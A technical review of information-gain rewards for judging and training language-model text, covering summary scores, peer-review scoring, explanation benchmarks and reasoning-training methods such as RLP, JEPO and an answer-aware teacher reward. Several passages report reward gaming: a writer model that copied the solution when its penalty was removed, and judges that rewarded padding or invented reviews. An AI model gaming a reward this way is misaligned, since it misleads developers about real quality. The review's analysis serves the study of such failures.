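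In Vasilyev and colleagues' news sample, BLANC's correlation with summary length was 0.51. The annotators also preferred longer summaries (0.41), so some of their agreement with BLANC may be due to length. Among summaries of 200 to 350 characters, BLANC's correlation with the ratings was only 0.15. BLANC correlated more strongly with the ratio of summary length to document length (0.76, compared with 0.43 for the annotators' ratings) than with summary length itself.

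Vasilyev and colleagues suggest dividing the score by that ratio when length shouldn't affect it. They also describe an option to discourage copying by skipping any document sentence that appears word for word in the summary, but they didn't use it in their main comparisons. A sentence copied with one word changed would not be skipped.

### Ranking systems and ranking single texts

The SummEval correlations with expert ratings compare systems, each averaged over 100 summaries. Averaging can turn a very weak correlation into a strong one. Suppose the systems' true quality has a variance of 1. For a single summary, the human rating and the automatic score each add variation with a variance of 9. These two variations are unrelated, so the score doesn't separate a system's good summaries from its bad ones. Across single summaries, the correlation between score and rating is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging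 over 100 summaries shrinks the added variance from 9 to 0.09, which raises the correlation across systems to 1/1.09, or 0.92.

A score can also correlate with human ratings across systems because it rewards copying. If the systems that copy more are also more accurate, such a score will rank the systems in roughly the right order, even if it misjudges summaries that state a fact correctly in new words.

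Reinforcement learning requires the harder kind of ranking, because it compares texts sampled for the same context. The score must pick the better of two texts about the same document, often by the same writer. The BLANC and German correlations are for single summaries, and they are lower than the best system-level figures. But they pool summaries of different documents, so they don't isolate this comparison.

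### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) compared BLANC with readers' choices between summaries. Twenty volunteers, among them researchers, nurses and students, asked questions from their own work. For each question, two language models summarised the same ten paper abstracts, once with a description of the volunteer and once without. The volunteer then compared the summaries in pairs and chose one from each pair. Over 420 comparisons, BLANC's agreement with these choices was 0.018, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

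Other scores did little better. The best, which checks whether a model can answer questions about the source from the summary, reached 0.173. Two language models used as judges scored between −0.179 and 0.158, depending on the judge and the question asked. Both were open models well short of the strongest available in 2026. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how consistent the human choices were or how high any score could have gone. The result is still discouraging for BLANC, because the test compared fluent summaries of the same material, which a modern writer model would produce during training.

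Cachola and colleagues also tested BLANC on altered summaries of scientific papers. The score never fell when they appended up to five sentences from unrelated papers, though it should have. When they rebuilt a summary one sentence at a time, BLANC rose in only 7% of the steps. This is hard to reconcile with its strong link to length in news summaries, and may be partly due to how they applied BLANC to long papers. BLANC did rise when a model rewrote the summary for a different audience, which the researchers counted as a loss of quality.

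*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic measures, reports that their correlations with human judgment are often absent or inconsistent from study to study. It cites evidence that language-model judges correlate better with human judgment than older measures do, but still only at low to moderate levels. *References Matter* (2025) cites a 2019 finding that measures which agree on weak summaries tend to disagree on better ones. The systems in SummEval predate modern language models, so their summaries may have been easier to tell apart than today's.

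Asking a model directly can work much better when the question is narrow. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model judged how well summaries covered the main arguments in a debate. Its scores had a correlation of 0.767 with human scores, compared with 0.402 for the best of six similarity measures. One of the six, BARTScore, is based on the probability a model gives one text after reading another.

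### Peer reviews without a reference answer

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, applied information gain to peer reviews, for which no correct answer exists. Their score, GEM, uses another review of the same paper as the target:

GEM = log q(other review | this review) − log q(other review)

Two reviewers who read a paper carefully should notice some of the same things, so a thoughtful review should make the other review easier to predict. Shared style and topic would also make it easier to predict. To limit their effect, GPT-4o first rewrites both reviews in a standard form. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, then computes the probability of one review with and without the other. A variant, GEM-S, also gives Llama the paper's abstract in both cases, so a review doesn't score higher for repeating it.

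An instructor had assigned grades of A, B or C to about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The Spearman correlation with these grades was 0.300 for the score without rewriting, 0.431 for GEM and 0.479 for GEM-S. When GPT-4o graded the reviews directly, the correlation was 0.537, so direct grading was somewhat more accurate on ordinary reviews.

The ranking changed under manipulation. The researchers took real reviews of 300 machine-learning papers, altered them in six ways and recorded how far the average score moved, in standard deviations:

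| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Delete, then let GPT-4o fill the holes | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Substitute a review based on the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | 0.72 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Pad with meaningless sentences | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.11 |

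GPT-4o's grade was the most sensitive to missing sentences, but it rose for rephrasing and padding, which add no content. It rose most for reviews invented by a model that had never seen the paper. GEM and GEM-S fell in all these cases.

It is unclear how much of GEM's resistance to manipulation comes from the information gain and how much from having GPT-4o clean up the text first. Scores without the rewriting step would help to separate the two, but the published scores for that version list the same three numbers for the first three manipulations and for the last three, which looks like a copying error. The manipulations were also fixed in advance, and nobody searched for text that GEM overrates, as training a writer model on GEM scores would.

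GEM rewards agreement with other reviewers, which doesn't always mean quality. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o would probably get the top score. Several large models outscored human reviewers on GEM and GEM-S, apparently because they repeated the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had listed. When the reader model was also given a summary of those points, human reviewers scored highest.

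Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, still measure shared information but drop the logarithm. They ask a language model whether two texts respond to the same source, and score how well it tells real pairs from shuffled ones. They chose this measure partly because McAllester and Stratos had proved a limit on certifying large amounts of mutual information, and they show that the limit is much milder for a bounded measure like theirs. Under four kinds of manipulation, their score ranked a faithful text above a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for models asked to judge quality. They concede that this protection against manipulation can fail if writers add shared but useless material to their texts. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) keeps GEM's log-probability difference, applies it to pairs of answers to the same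 question, and uses it for training as well as evaluation.

### Explanations of a model's behaviour

The target can also be what another model will do. In Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, GPT-4 was the reader and had to predict the probability that a smaller model would answer "yes" to questions about subjects such as hiring, flattery and moral dilemmas. For each test question it saw ten similar questions with the smaller model's answers, either alone or with an explanation of each answer. It never saw an explanation of the test answer itself, which rules out the most direct leakage. (Some scores for rationales instead let the reader see such an explanation and correct for leakage afterwards.)

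The researchers measured error as the KL divergence between predicted and actual answer probabilities. The smaller model's uncertainty is the same with or without explanations, so any fall in this divergence is the information gain. They tried four kinds of explanation. One showed a similar question that drew a different answer, one gave the model's own step-by-step justification, and two listed the words that had most influenced the model.

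None of the explanations beat the control on average across both models studied. The mean divergence for one model was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without them and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. The divergence changed more on a few topics. Contrasting questions cut it from 0.19 to 0.15 on flattery for one model, while the other model's justifications raised it from 0.12 to 0.27 on questions about that model's awareness of its own situation.

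GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues replaced the smaller model with a simple formula, giving GPT-4 a rough description of the formula cut the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving it the exact weights cut the divergence to 0.16. Human predictors, tested on part of the benchmark, got no clear overall benefit from the four kinds of explanation either.

A later test had a more favourable result. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed five reader models a question with another model's answer and explanation. The readers then predicted that model's answer to a second question that differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age. For all 18 models in the study, explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of the errors they made without explanations. A model's own explanations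 helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer.

Better models can't fully explain the difference from *ALMANACS*, because explanations by models with 1 billion parameters or fewer also helped. The task was also easier, since it used one explanation and a closely matched case, while *ALMANACS* used ten explanations and a case with unfamiliar details. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) sets up a similar before-and-after comparison with both people and models.

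Between 5% and 15% of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues collected led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one scenario, for instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle hit four men, citing a principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the men and women changed places. Such a case counts as one error in an accuracy score, but an information-gain reward could penalize it much more. When a reader starts undecided, becoming confidently wrong lowers the reward by more bits than becoming confidently right raises it.

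## Training a model's own thoughts by how well it then predicts the text

A reader model's loss agrees only loosely with people's judgments of finished text. That matters less when the text is a model's own reasoning, because no person has to find it useful. In the experiments below, the same network writes and reads each thought, and the reward depends on how well the network then predicts the target. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2024), an early example, trained a model to write short thoughts while reading ordinary text and favoured thoughts that made the following words easier to predict.

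Later experiments found that this training makes models noticeably better at mathematics and science questions when the target is a single token or a short answer. But when the target is a long answer, such as a proof, the thoughts can shrink to almost nothing.

### Thinking before one token

Hatamizadeh and colleagues apply their method, RLP, near the end of pretraining, when the model is still learning from raw text. The training program picks one token at random from each document. The model sees the text before that token and is told to think briefly about what comes next. It writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. Each thought's reward is the log-probability the model gives the real token after that thought, minus the log-probability the slowly updated copy gives it without thinking. Because RLP updates the model only through the thought tokens, the model has to improve mainly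 by writing better thoughts.

Thinking before every token of a 1,000-token document could take 33 million generated tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected rewards, averaged over all positions, equal the fall in loss per token on the whole text, so the reward at one random position per document is enough for an unbiased estimate of that fall. They also prove that the expected reward never exceeds the gain the model would get by averaging its predictions over all the thoughts it might write.

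Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that even when every thought in a group is harmful, training should promote the least harmful one, because moving probability from worse thoughts to better ones raises the expected reward. In their worked example, four thoughts have gains of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3, and one update raises the average from −0.55 to −0.53. One thought later reaches a positive gain, but only because the example assumes that gains improve between updates. This doesn't show that thinking ends up better than not thinking, and the model can't choose to skip thinking because it must always write at least one token of thought.

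### Gains on mathematics and science tests

In the main experiment, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of academic papers, textbooks and web text. A control model continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. Both models and the original then received the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning on checkable math problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks and on three that cover science and general knowledge. The mathematics averages are recalculated from the individual scores because the published ones divide the sum of five scores by six.

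| Benchmarks | Original model | Ordinary pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.2 | 36.9 | 38.1 |
| Science | 34.5 | 32.0 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics, after further training | 41.2 | 41.6 | 43.2 |
| Science, after further training | 42.4 | 42.7 | 45.7 |

Ordinary pretraining on the same text produced most of the improvement in mathematics. RLP's lead came mainly from science, where ordinary pretraining lowered the score. After further training, RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining shrank from 7.7 points to 3.0 in science and grew from 1.2 to 1.7 in mathematics, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding.

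Some of these differences are small enough that chance could matter. In a separate test, Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried four speeds for the slowly updated copy, and the overall average ranged from 38.8 to 39.5. The speed should have no effect on training because the baseline cancels out of each update, so this spread of about 0.7 points may be ordinary variation between runs.

RLP also uses far more computation per document than ordinary pretraining because it has to generate the thoughts. To allow for this, the researchers trained another control on 6 billion tokens of reasoning problems, while RLP used 170 million tokens from the same collection. The original model averaged 34.2%, the control 38.0% and RLP 43.4%. The comparison favored the control because it counted generating a token as equal to training on one, although training takes about three times as many operations.

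Extra computation therefore doesn't explain the gain, but practice at thinking might, because success on these benchmarks often depends on written reasoning and ordinary pretraining never has the model write a thought. A fairer comparison is with RPT, an earlier method that also has the model think before a token but rewards it only for guessing the token correctly. When both methods trained on the same mathematics documents, RLP averaged 43.4% and RPT 41.7%, so most of the improvement over the original model's roughly 35% didn't depend on the information-gain reward. However, RPT had rewards on more tokens in that test. With the number of rewarded tokens matched on another dataset, RLP scored 42.9% and RPT 35.7%. This suggests that a graded reward improves the model more per rewarded token than a right/wrong one.

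The largest gain was in a 12-billion-parameter model, whose overall average rose from 42.8% to 61.3% after 250 million tokens of RLP. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 54% to 79%. After the further training, its overall lead was 2.8 points. The model had already been trained on almost 20 trillion tokens, about 80,000 times as many as RLP used, so it probably learned to use knowledge it already had. Shen and colleagues make the related criticism that such rewards strengthen a preference the model already has.

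The permitted length of the thoughts had a surprisingly large effect:

| Maximum thought length in training (tokens) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No RLP | 34.0 |
| 64 | 11.5 |
| 512 | 24.7 |
| 1,024 | 38.9 |
| 2,048 | 42.2 |
| 4,096 | 42.2 |

With a limit of 64 tokens, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 54% to 3%. A likely reason is that the model learned to stop after a few words. A few words may be enough to predict the next token of a document, but they leave no room to work through a problem. Training on prediction can therefore damage reasoning if the thoughts that help with prediction differ from those the model needs later.

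### Probability or log-probability

The other methods reward thoughts for making the reference answer to a question more likely. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the probability of that answer, rather than its logarithm, as the reward. They call the method VeriFree because it doesn't need a program or another model to verify answers.

Suppose a thought leaves the model with a 30% chance of giving the right answer. A right/wrong reward scores one sampled answer, so it is 1 about three times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree's reward is 0.3 every time. If only one string counts as correct, the two rewards have the same average, but VeriFree's is less noisy. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a second model judging correctness reached 65.9%.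 For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were practically equal.

Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. When the reward is the probability of a long answer, which is close to zero, the updates are close to zero as well. The gradient of a probability, which determines how training changes the weights, equals the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability itself. For a 200-token proof, at the starting loss of one of the models that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained, that probability is about 10⁻¹¹², so the model doesn't learn.

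The same factor changes what the model learns from short answers. Compared with a log-probability reward, VeriFree weights an answer with probability 0.5 fifty times as heavily as one with probability 0.01. VeriFree therefore concentrates training on questions the model can nearly answer, while a log-probability reward gives more weight to answers to which the model assigns very low probability.

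Averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens, instead of multiplying them, avoids the problem with length. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that this variant did almost as well as log-probability on long answers.

### Combining several thoughts

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logarithm. Its method, JEPO, is designed to raise the overall probability that the model reaches the reference answer, averaged over the thoughts it might write. A plain log-probability reward takes the logarithm for each thought and then averages, which understates the logarithm of the overall probability. JEPO averages the probabilities over a group of thoughts before taking the logarithm, which gives a closer estimate as the group grows.

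For example, if one thought gives the answer a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 1/32, the average log-probability is −3 bits, while the logarithm of the average probability is −1.91 bits. JEPO credits each thought with the difference between the group's score and the score the group would have without that thought. The good thought gets 3.09 and the bad one −0.91, whereas comparing their log-probabilities directly would give 4 and −4. JEPO therefore penalizes an occasional bad thought less, as long as another thought in the group predicts the answer well.

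JEPO rewards thoughts and also trains the model directly on the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues object to a simpler version in which this direct training is equally strong after every thought. In their example, a thought ends with 7 apples when the right answer is 6, and training the model to write "6" after that thought teaches it to disregard its own reasoning. VeriFree avoids this by weighting the direct training by the answer's probability, but that weight becomes close to zero for long answers.

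JEPO partly avoids both problems when it uses a group of thoughts. Its formula weights each thought by its share of the group's total probability, so the weights in the two-thought example are 94% and 6%. The weights always add up to 100%, however unlikely the answer is, so the direct training doesn't vanish on a proof.

### Short answers: similar accuracy, different confidence

Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a team led from Meta, compared these rewards on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which each have 3 billion parameters. For short answers, they used math problems from the MATH and DeepScaleR collections. They measured greedy accuracy, which is the model's score when it always outputs its most likely token, and sampled accuracy, which is its score when tokens are sampled according to their probabilities. They also measured perplexity on the reference answers. A perplexity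 of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

The results for Llama on MATH, with 32 thoughts per question, were:

| Training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Thought length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 327 |
| Right/wrong reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 321 |
| Probability reward | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 314 |
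| Log-probability reward | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 299 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, no thoughts | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 5 |

The greedy scores of the three rewards are too close to rank. Log-probability leads the right/wrong reward by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between two runs. It scores lower than the right/wrong reward when the group has only four thoughts. Across both models and both collections, its lead with 32 thoughts ranged from −0.4 to 3.9 points.

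The differences in sampled accuracy and perplexity are much larger, and both follow from how the rewards treat uncertainty. Suppose that, after thinking, a model has good reason to consider one answer 60% likely and another 40% likely. A right/wrong reward is highest if the model always gives the first answer, which is correct 60% of the time, whereas sampling the two answers at 60% and 40% would be correct only 52% of the time. A log-probability reward is highest if the model keeps the 60% and 40% probabilities, because complete confidence in the first answer would bring an infinite penalty whenever the second was right. A model trained this way therefore spreads its probability across answers, so random sampling often draws one that the model considers less likely, which greedy decoding avoids.

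Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that sampling also explains an earlier disappointing result for log-probability rewards. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on MATH, JEPO with a group of four thoughts matched a right/wrong reward on test questions, while the plain log-probability version did worse. With greedy decoding, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain version.

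Thoughts clearly helped on these problems. When Llama was fine-tuned to answer immediately, its accuracy was 14%, about a third of what it reached with thoughts. Yet its perplexity was 2.6, not far above the 2.2 achieved with the log-probability reward. A small improvement in prediction can therefore accompany a large improvement in problem solving, because much of an answer's wording is easy to predict without solving the problem.

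### Long answers: the thoughts shrink

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 responses to everyday instructions. No program can reliably check such answers, so the researchers measured only how well the trained models predicted the reference text.

| Model and target | Thought length, before → after log-probability training | Perplexity before | Log-probability reward | Probability reward | Fine-tuning, no thoughts |
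|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 → 9 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 → 5 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 3.27 | 2.77 |
| Llama, instructions | 134 → 14 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 4.84 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, instructions | 84 → 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 3.66 | 2.44 |

The lengths include formatting, which takes five tokens even when there is no thought. After training with log-probability rewards, the models wrote at most a few words before answering, and they predicted the reference text no better than models that had never thought. Models trained with the probability reward kept writing long thoughts on proofs, but only because they learned almost nothing from that reward.

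On the math problems with short answers, thoughts also became shorter early in log-probability training, but they grew back.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the early drop to a pattern in the untrained models. They generated 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems and found that, within a single problem, longer thoughts went with a lower log-probability for the reference answer on average. On proofs, the pattern disappeared when they pooled thoughts from different problems, but training compares only thoughts about the same problem. Shorter thoughts therefore earned higher rewards from the start.

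One possible reason is that the models weren't adapted to having a thought between question and answer. Before training, they predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after one of their own thoughts. The researchers tried to fix this by first training Llama to predict proofs that followed thoughts from the original model, without training the thoughts. When they then trained the thoughts, the length settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of collapsing. But perplexity still only matched that of fine-tuning without thoughts.

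They also tried to preserve the thoughts directly. One attempt penalized the model more strongly for drifting from its original behaviour. Another set a minimum thought length, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens, and reduced the reward for each token a thought fell short. Both attempts produced longer thoughts, but the models predicted the reference answers less well.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. One of their hypotheses is that long thoughts take longer to improve, because a single score gives little information about which of several hundred tokens helped. They point out that this doesn't explain why thoughts on short-answer problems shrink under a log-probability reward but not under a probability reward. If it were right, the minimum-length penalty should also have worked. Another hypothesis is that a long answer, unlike one of a few tokens, gives the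 model enough steps to reason internally while it writes.

### What the shrinkage shows

The way the reward scores a proof probably contributes too. The model predicts each token of the reference proof given all the earlier ones. Halfway through, it already has half of a correct argument to work from, so a thought written before the proof adds little. The thought may also plan a different proof, which can make the reference proof harder to predict even if the planned one is valid. When the answer is a number or a short expression, there are few earlier tokens to help, and the model may be able to predict it only by solving the problem first.

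The model can also learn to do without thoughts. A thought that depends only on the question adds no information in Shannon's sense, so it can earn a reward only by correcting the reader's errors. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also train the reader directly on the reference answers, which corrects some of the same errors in its weights. Once the model has learned the usual style and structure of proofs, a thought about them no longer earns a reward. On MATH, fine-tuning reached only 14% accuracy, which shows that direct training couldn't replace the thoughts, and they recovered.

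The reward should therefore produce this shrinkage when thoughts don't improve prediction. The shrinkage is weak evidence about whether thinking helps a model write correct proofs, because perplexity on one reference proof depends on the wording of the proof as well as the validity of its argument. A model might think for 400 tokens, find a sound proof and still give the reference text a low probability.

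Tang and colleagues report better results from training thoughts on proofs. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and at both sizes JEPO reached a lower loss on unseen proofs than fine-tuning without thoughts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say this training was about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. In their shorter run of JEPO on proofs, Llama's thoughts shrank to 34 tokens and its perplexity matched that of fine-tuning. Model size may matter as well as training time, since the two teams' models also differed in size.

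JEPO's result depended on direct training on the proofs. When Tang and colleagues removed it from the 70-billion-parameter run and rewarded only the thoughts, the loss levelled off at a worse value. On MATH, the best setting gave direct training little or no weight, because a large weight encouraged the model to memorise answers regardless of its thoughts. Tang and colleagues suggest this difference arises because a thought about a short problem contains the whole solution, while a thought about a proof is more of an outline, and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

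The content of the outlines may not explain JEPO's advantage over fine-tuning. JEPO pairs each proof with several different thoughts, and Tang and colleagues note that this adds variety to the training data. That variety can reduce overfitting even if the thoughts are useless. Training a control on the same proofs, each preceded by thoughts about unrelated problems, would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also measures only the loss on reference proofs, because Tang and colleagues considered generated proofs too hard to grade reliably.

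They did grade answers in an intermediate case, a collection of about 22,000 math problems. A program can't check the answers to at least 40% of them, such as an inequality that can be written in several ways. A 70-billion-parameter model judged the answers that the program rejected. By this combined measure, the model being trained improved faster with JEPO than with a right/wrong reward and ended slightly ahead, especially on the uncheckable problems. By the program's score alone, it improved slightly faster with the right/wrong reward.

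The right/wrong reward raised accuracy on this collection without improving the model's loss on the reference answers. The checking program accepts many ways of writing the same answer, so a model can become more accurate without assigning more probability to the version in the dataset. A log-probability reward gives credit only for that version.

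## Training explanations written with the answer in view

A model that writes a thought before answering can't copy the answer, because it hasn't seen it. Cetin and colleagues deliberately give up that safeguard by showing the writing model the solution. Their employer, Sakana AI, summarises this as learning to teach instead of learning to solve. They want the model to produce training data. Developers often train a large model to solve problems and then fine-tune smaller models on its reasoning, but a good problem solver doesn't necessarily write reasoning that other models can learn from.

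The writer and the reader each have 7 billion parameters. After training the writer, Cetin and colleagues fine-tune other models, the students, on its explanations to see whether the students improve at new problems.

### A reward with a penalty for surprising steps

For each explanation, the training program assembles the question, the explanation and the solution in the format that a student will later learn from. It runs the reader over this text and computes

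support = average of log q(solution token) + α × minimum of log q(solution token)

penalty = average of KL(writer ‖ reader) + α × maximum of KL(writer ‖ reader)

reward = support − λ × penalty

The first line covers the tokens of the solution, where q is the reader's probability given the question, the explanation and the solution so far. This is a log-probability reward with extra weight on the token the reader predicts worst. The second line covers the tokens of the explanation. At each token it takes the KL divergence between the writer's next-token probabilities, computed with the solution in view, and the reader's, computed without it. Cetin and colleagues set α to 0.01 and λ to 3 so that the components start at roughly the same size.

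The penalty discourages copying. If the writer has been given the answer, 391, and is certain to write it next, while the reader gives that token a probability of 1/64, the divergence at that token is 6 bits. A step that both models are certain of adds nothing. The penalty is zero only if the reader, without the solution, would have written the same explanation with the same probabilities. It therefore pulls the writer towards reasoning that the reader might have produced itself, while the first term favours the versions that lead to the right solution. One drawback is that the penalty can be as large for a clever idea as for a leaked answer, since the reader may give both a low probability.

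The minimum and maximum terms keep single tokens from having almost no effect on the score of a long text. In a 300-token solution, one token might carry the answer while the rest are routine wording. If the reader gives that token a probability of 1/1,024, its loss is 10 bits, but this lowers the average log-probability by only 0.03. The minimum term subtracts another 0.1.

The maximum term does the same for the explanation. A single 6-bit leap in a 300-token explanation adds 0.02 to the average divergence, and padding the explanation to 600 tokens halves that to 0.01. The maximum term adds 0.06 at either length. There is still some incentive to pad because padding lowers the average, but each added token could also raise the maximum.

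### What the students learned

Cetin and colleagues trained the writer for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They then had it explain the same problems and fine-tuned students on the unedited explanations. The comparison students learned from reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, produced for the same problems. Bespoke Labs had collected and post-processed those traces. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on AIME 2024 and MATH 500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

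| Student | Untrained | R1 traces, 1,000 problems | Writer's explanations, 1,000 problems | R1 traces, all problems | Writer's explanations, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

Students did better with the writer's explanations in all four comparisons, including those where the student was more than four times the writer's size. The leads with the full data are small, though, and each student answered each question only once. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer accounts for more than a third of the smaller student's lead and almost two-thirds of the larger one's. The leads with 1,000 problems are more convincing. On a separate coding benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter student did slightly worse with the writer's explanations (34.6%) than with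 R1's traces (36.1%).

Cetin and colleagues also briefly fine-tuned the writer on R1's traces before reinforcement learning, and the reader was a model that Bespoke Labs had already fine-tuned on them. The paper prints both the trained writer's explanation and R1's trace in full for only one problem, and the two match almost word for word. That could be a printing error, or the writer may have memorised the trace.

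A comparison with a teacher of the same size is stronger evidence for the reward. Cetin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter starting model in the usual way, to get answers right, and used its reasoning to prepare a student for further reinforcement learning. After that training, the student scored 38.6%, or 43.9% when another model had first cleaned up the reasoning. A student prepared with the writer's explanations scored 50.5%, and one prepared with R1's traces scored 48.3%.

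The reward also identified useful explanations before any reinforcement learning. Cetin and colleagues sampled 16 explanations per problem from the writer at that stage, ranked them by reward, and trained 16 students, one on all the top-ranked explanations, one on all the second-ranked, and so on. The correlation between rank and student performance was over 0.89. The ranking compares texts about the same problem, as reinforcement learning does. But each student learned from thousands of explanations, so the correlation could be strong even if the reward only weakly predicted how useful a single explanation was.

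The writer's skill carried over to the countdown puzzle, in which a solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. The writer had never trained on such puzzles, but students that learned from its explanations of them scored higher than the 50.8% reached by a model trained directly on the puzzle with reinforcement learning.

### The writer that repeated the solution

Cetin and colleagues trained two more writers, each with part of the reward removed, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter students on their explanations. The scores are again percentages:

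| Reward used to train the writer | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| No minimum or maximum (α = 0) | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Untrained student, for comparison | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |

Without the penalty, the writer learned to repeat the solution. One problem was to write a program that calculates how many sheets of paper are needed to print N pages double-sided. The writer's text reproduced the solution's sections on the approach, the code and the explanation, including their headings. Copying earns close to the maximum reward, as theory predicts. The training algorithm's standard penalty for drifting too far from a reference model was still active in this run, but it didn't prevent the copying.

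Students trained on these copies did worse than an untrained student. A likely reason is that they learned to imitate text with no reasoning in it. At test time, such a student starts writing a finished solution before it has worked anything out.

Without the minimum and maximum terms, the explanations grew to almost twice the length of R1's traces, compared with 39% longer under the full reward. On the printing problem, the writer found the right formula, (N + 1) / 2 rounded down, and then repeatedly checked it for the same few values of N. Its students still averaged 47.4%, slightly above those that learned from R1. A person would find the repetition tedious, but it lowered the students' average by only about two points.

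The first ablation shows that a text can score very well on the reader's log-probability and still be worthless for learning, even when the learner is the same kind of model as the reader. The experiments had no human readers, so they don't show whether the full reward produces explanations that people can use. The penalty measures how likely each token is for one particular model, which had already learned R1's style, and a person might need a definition that this model can do without. The students also imitated thousands of explanations to learn a general way of working, whereas a person usually reads one explanation to understand one problem.

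Cetin and colleagues report that some of R1's traces relied on calculators or included jokes, while the writer's explanations of the same problems were better grounded. But they chose these examples because the reward differed most, so the examples illustrate what the reward scores higher and don't test it independently.

### Measuring leakage

Researchers ran into leakage earlier, when they used models to evaluate rationales, which are short texts that justify an answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how much a rationale helps a reader model predict another model's answer. They call a rationale leaking if the reader can predict the answer from the rationale alone, without the question. They compute the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, and then average the two:

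LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking rationales + gain among non-leaking rationales)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 rationales leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 100 lower it by 10. The ordinary average is a gain of 17 points, but the LAS score is 5.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, so about 3% of the explanations in the second dataset determine half the score. The leak detector is also imperfect. When three of the researchers took the reader's place, they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 rationales that the model had classed as non-leaking.

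They also turned the idea into a training reward:

reward = α × q(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × q(answer | explanation)

This resembles an information gain, but the second term leaves out the question instead of the explanation. A writer scores well if the reader needs both the question and the explanation to find the answer. In one setting, training on a version of this objective cut leakage from 86% to 75%, but only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant. Training with reinforcement learning was unstable.

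Human ratings might not have solved the problem. Crowd workers rated explanations on a five-point scale, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the reader model could guess the answer from the explanation alone. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, changed the baseline instead. They turn the question and answer into a plain statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", and measure what the rationale adds to it:

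REV = log g(answer | rationale, statement) − log g′(answer | statement)

The models g and g′ are fine-tuned to predict the answer, one with the rationale and the other without it. A rationale that only restates the answer should score about zero, because the baseline already contains the answer.

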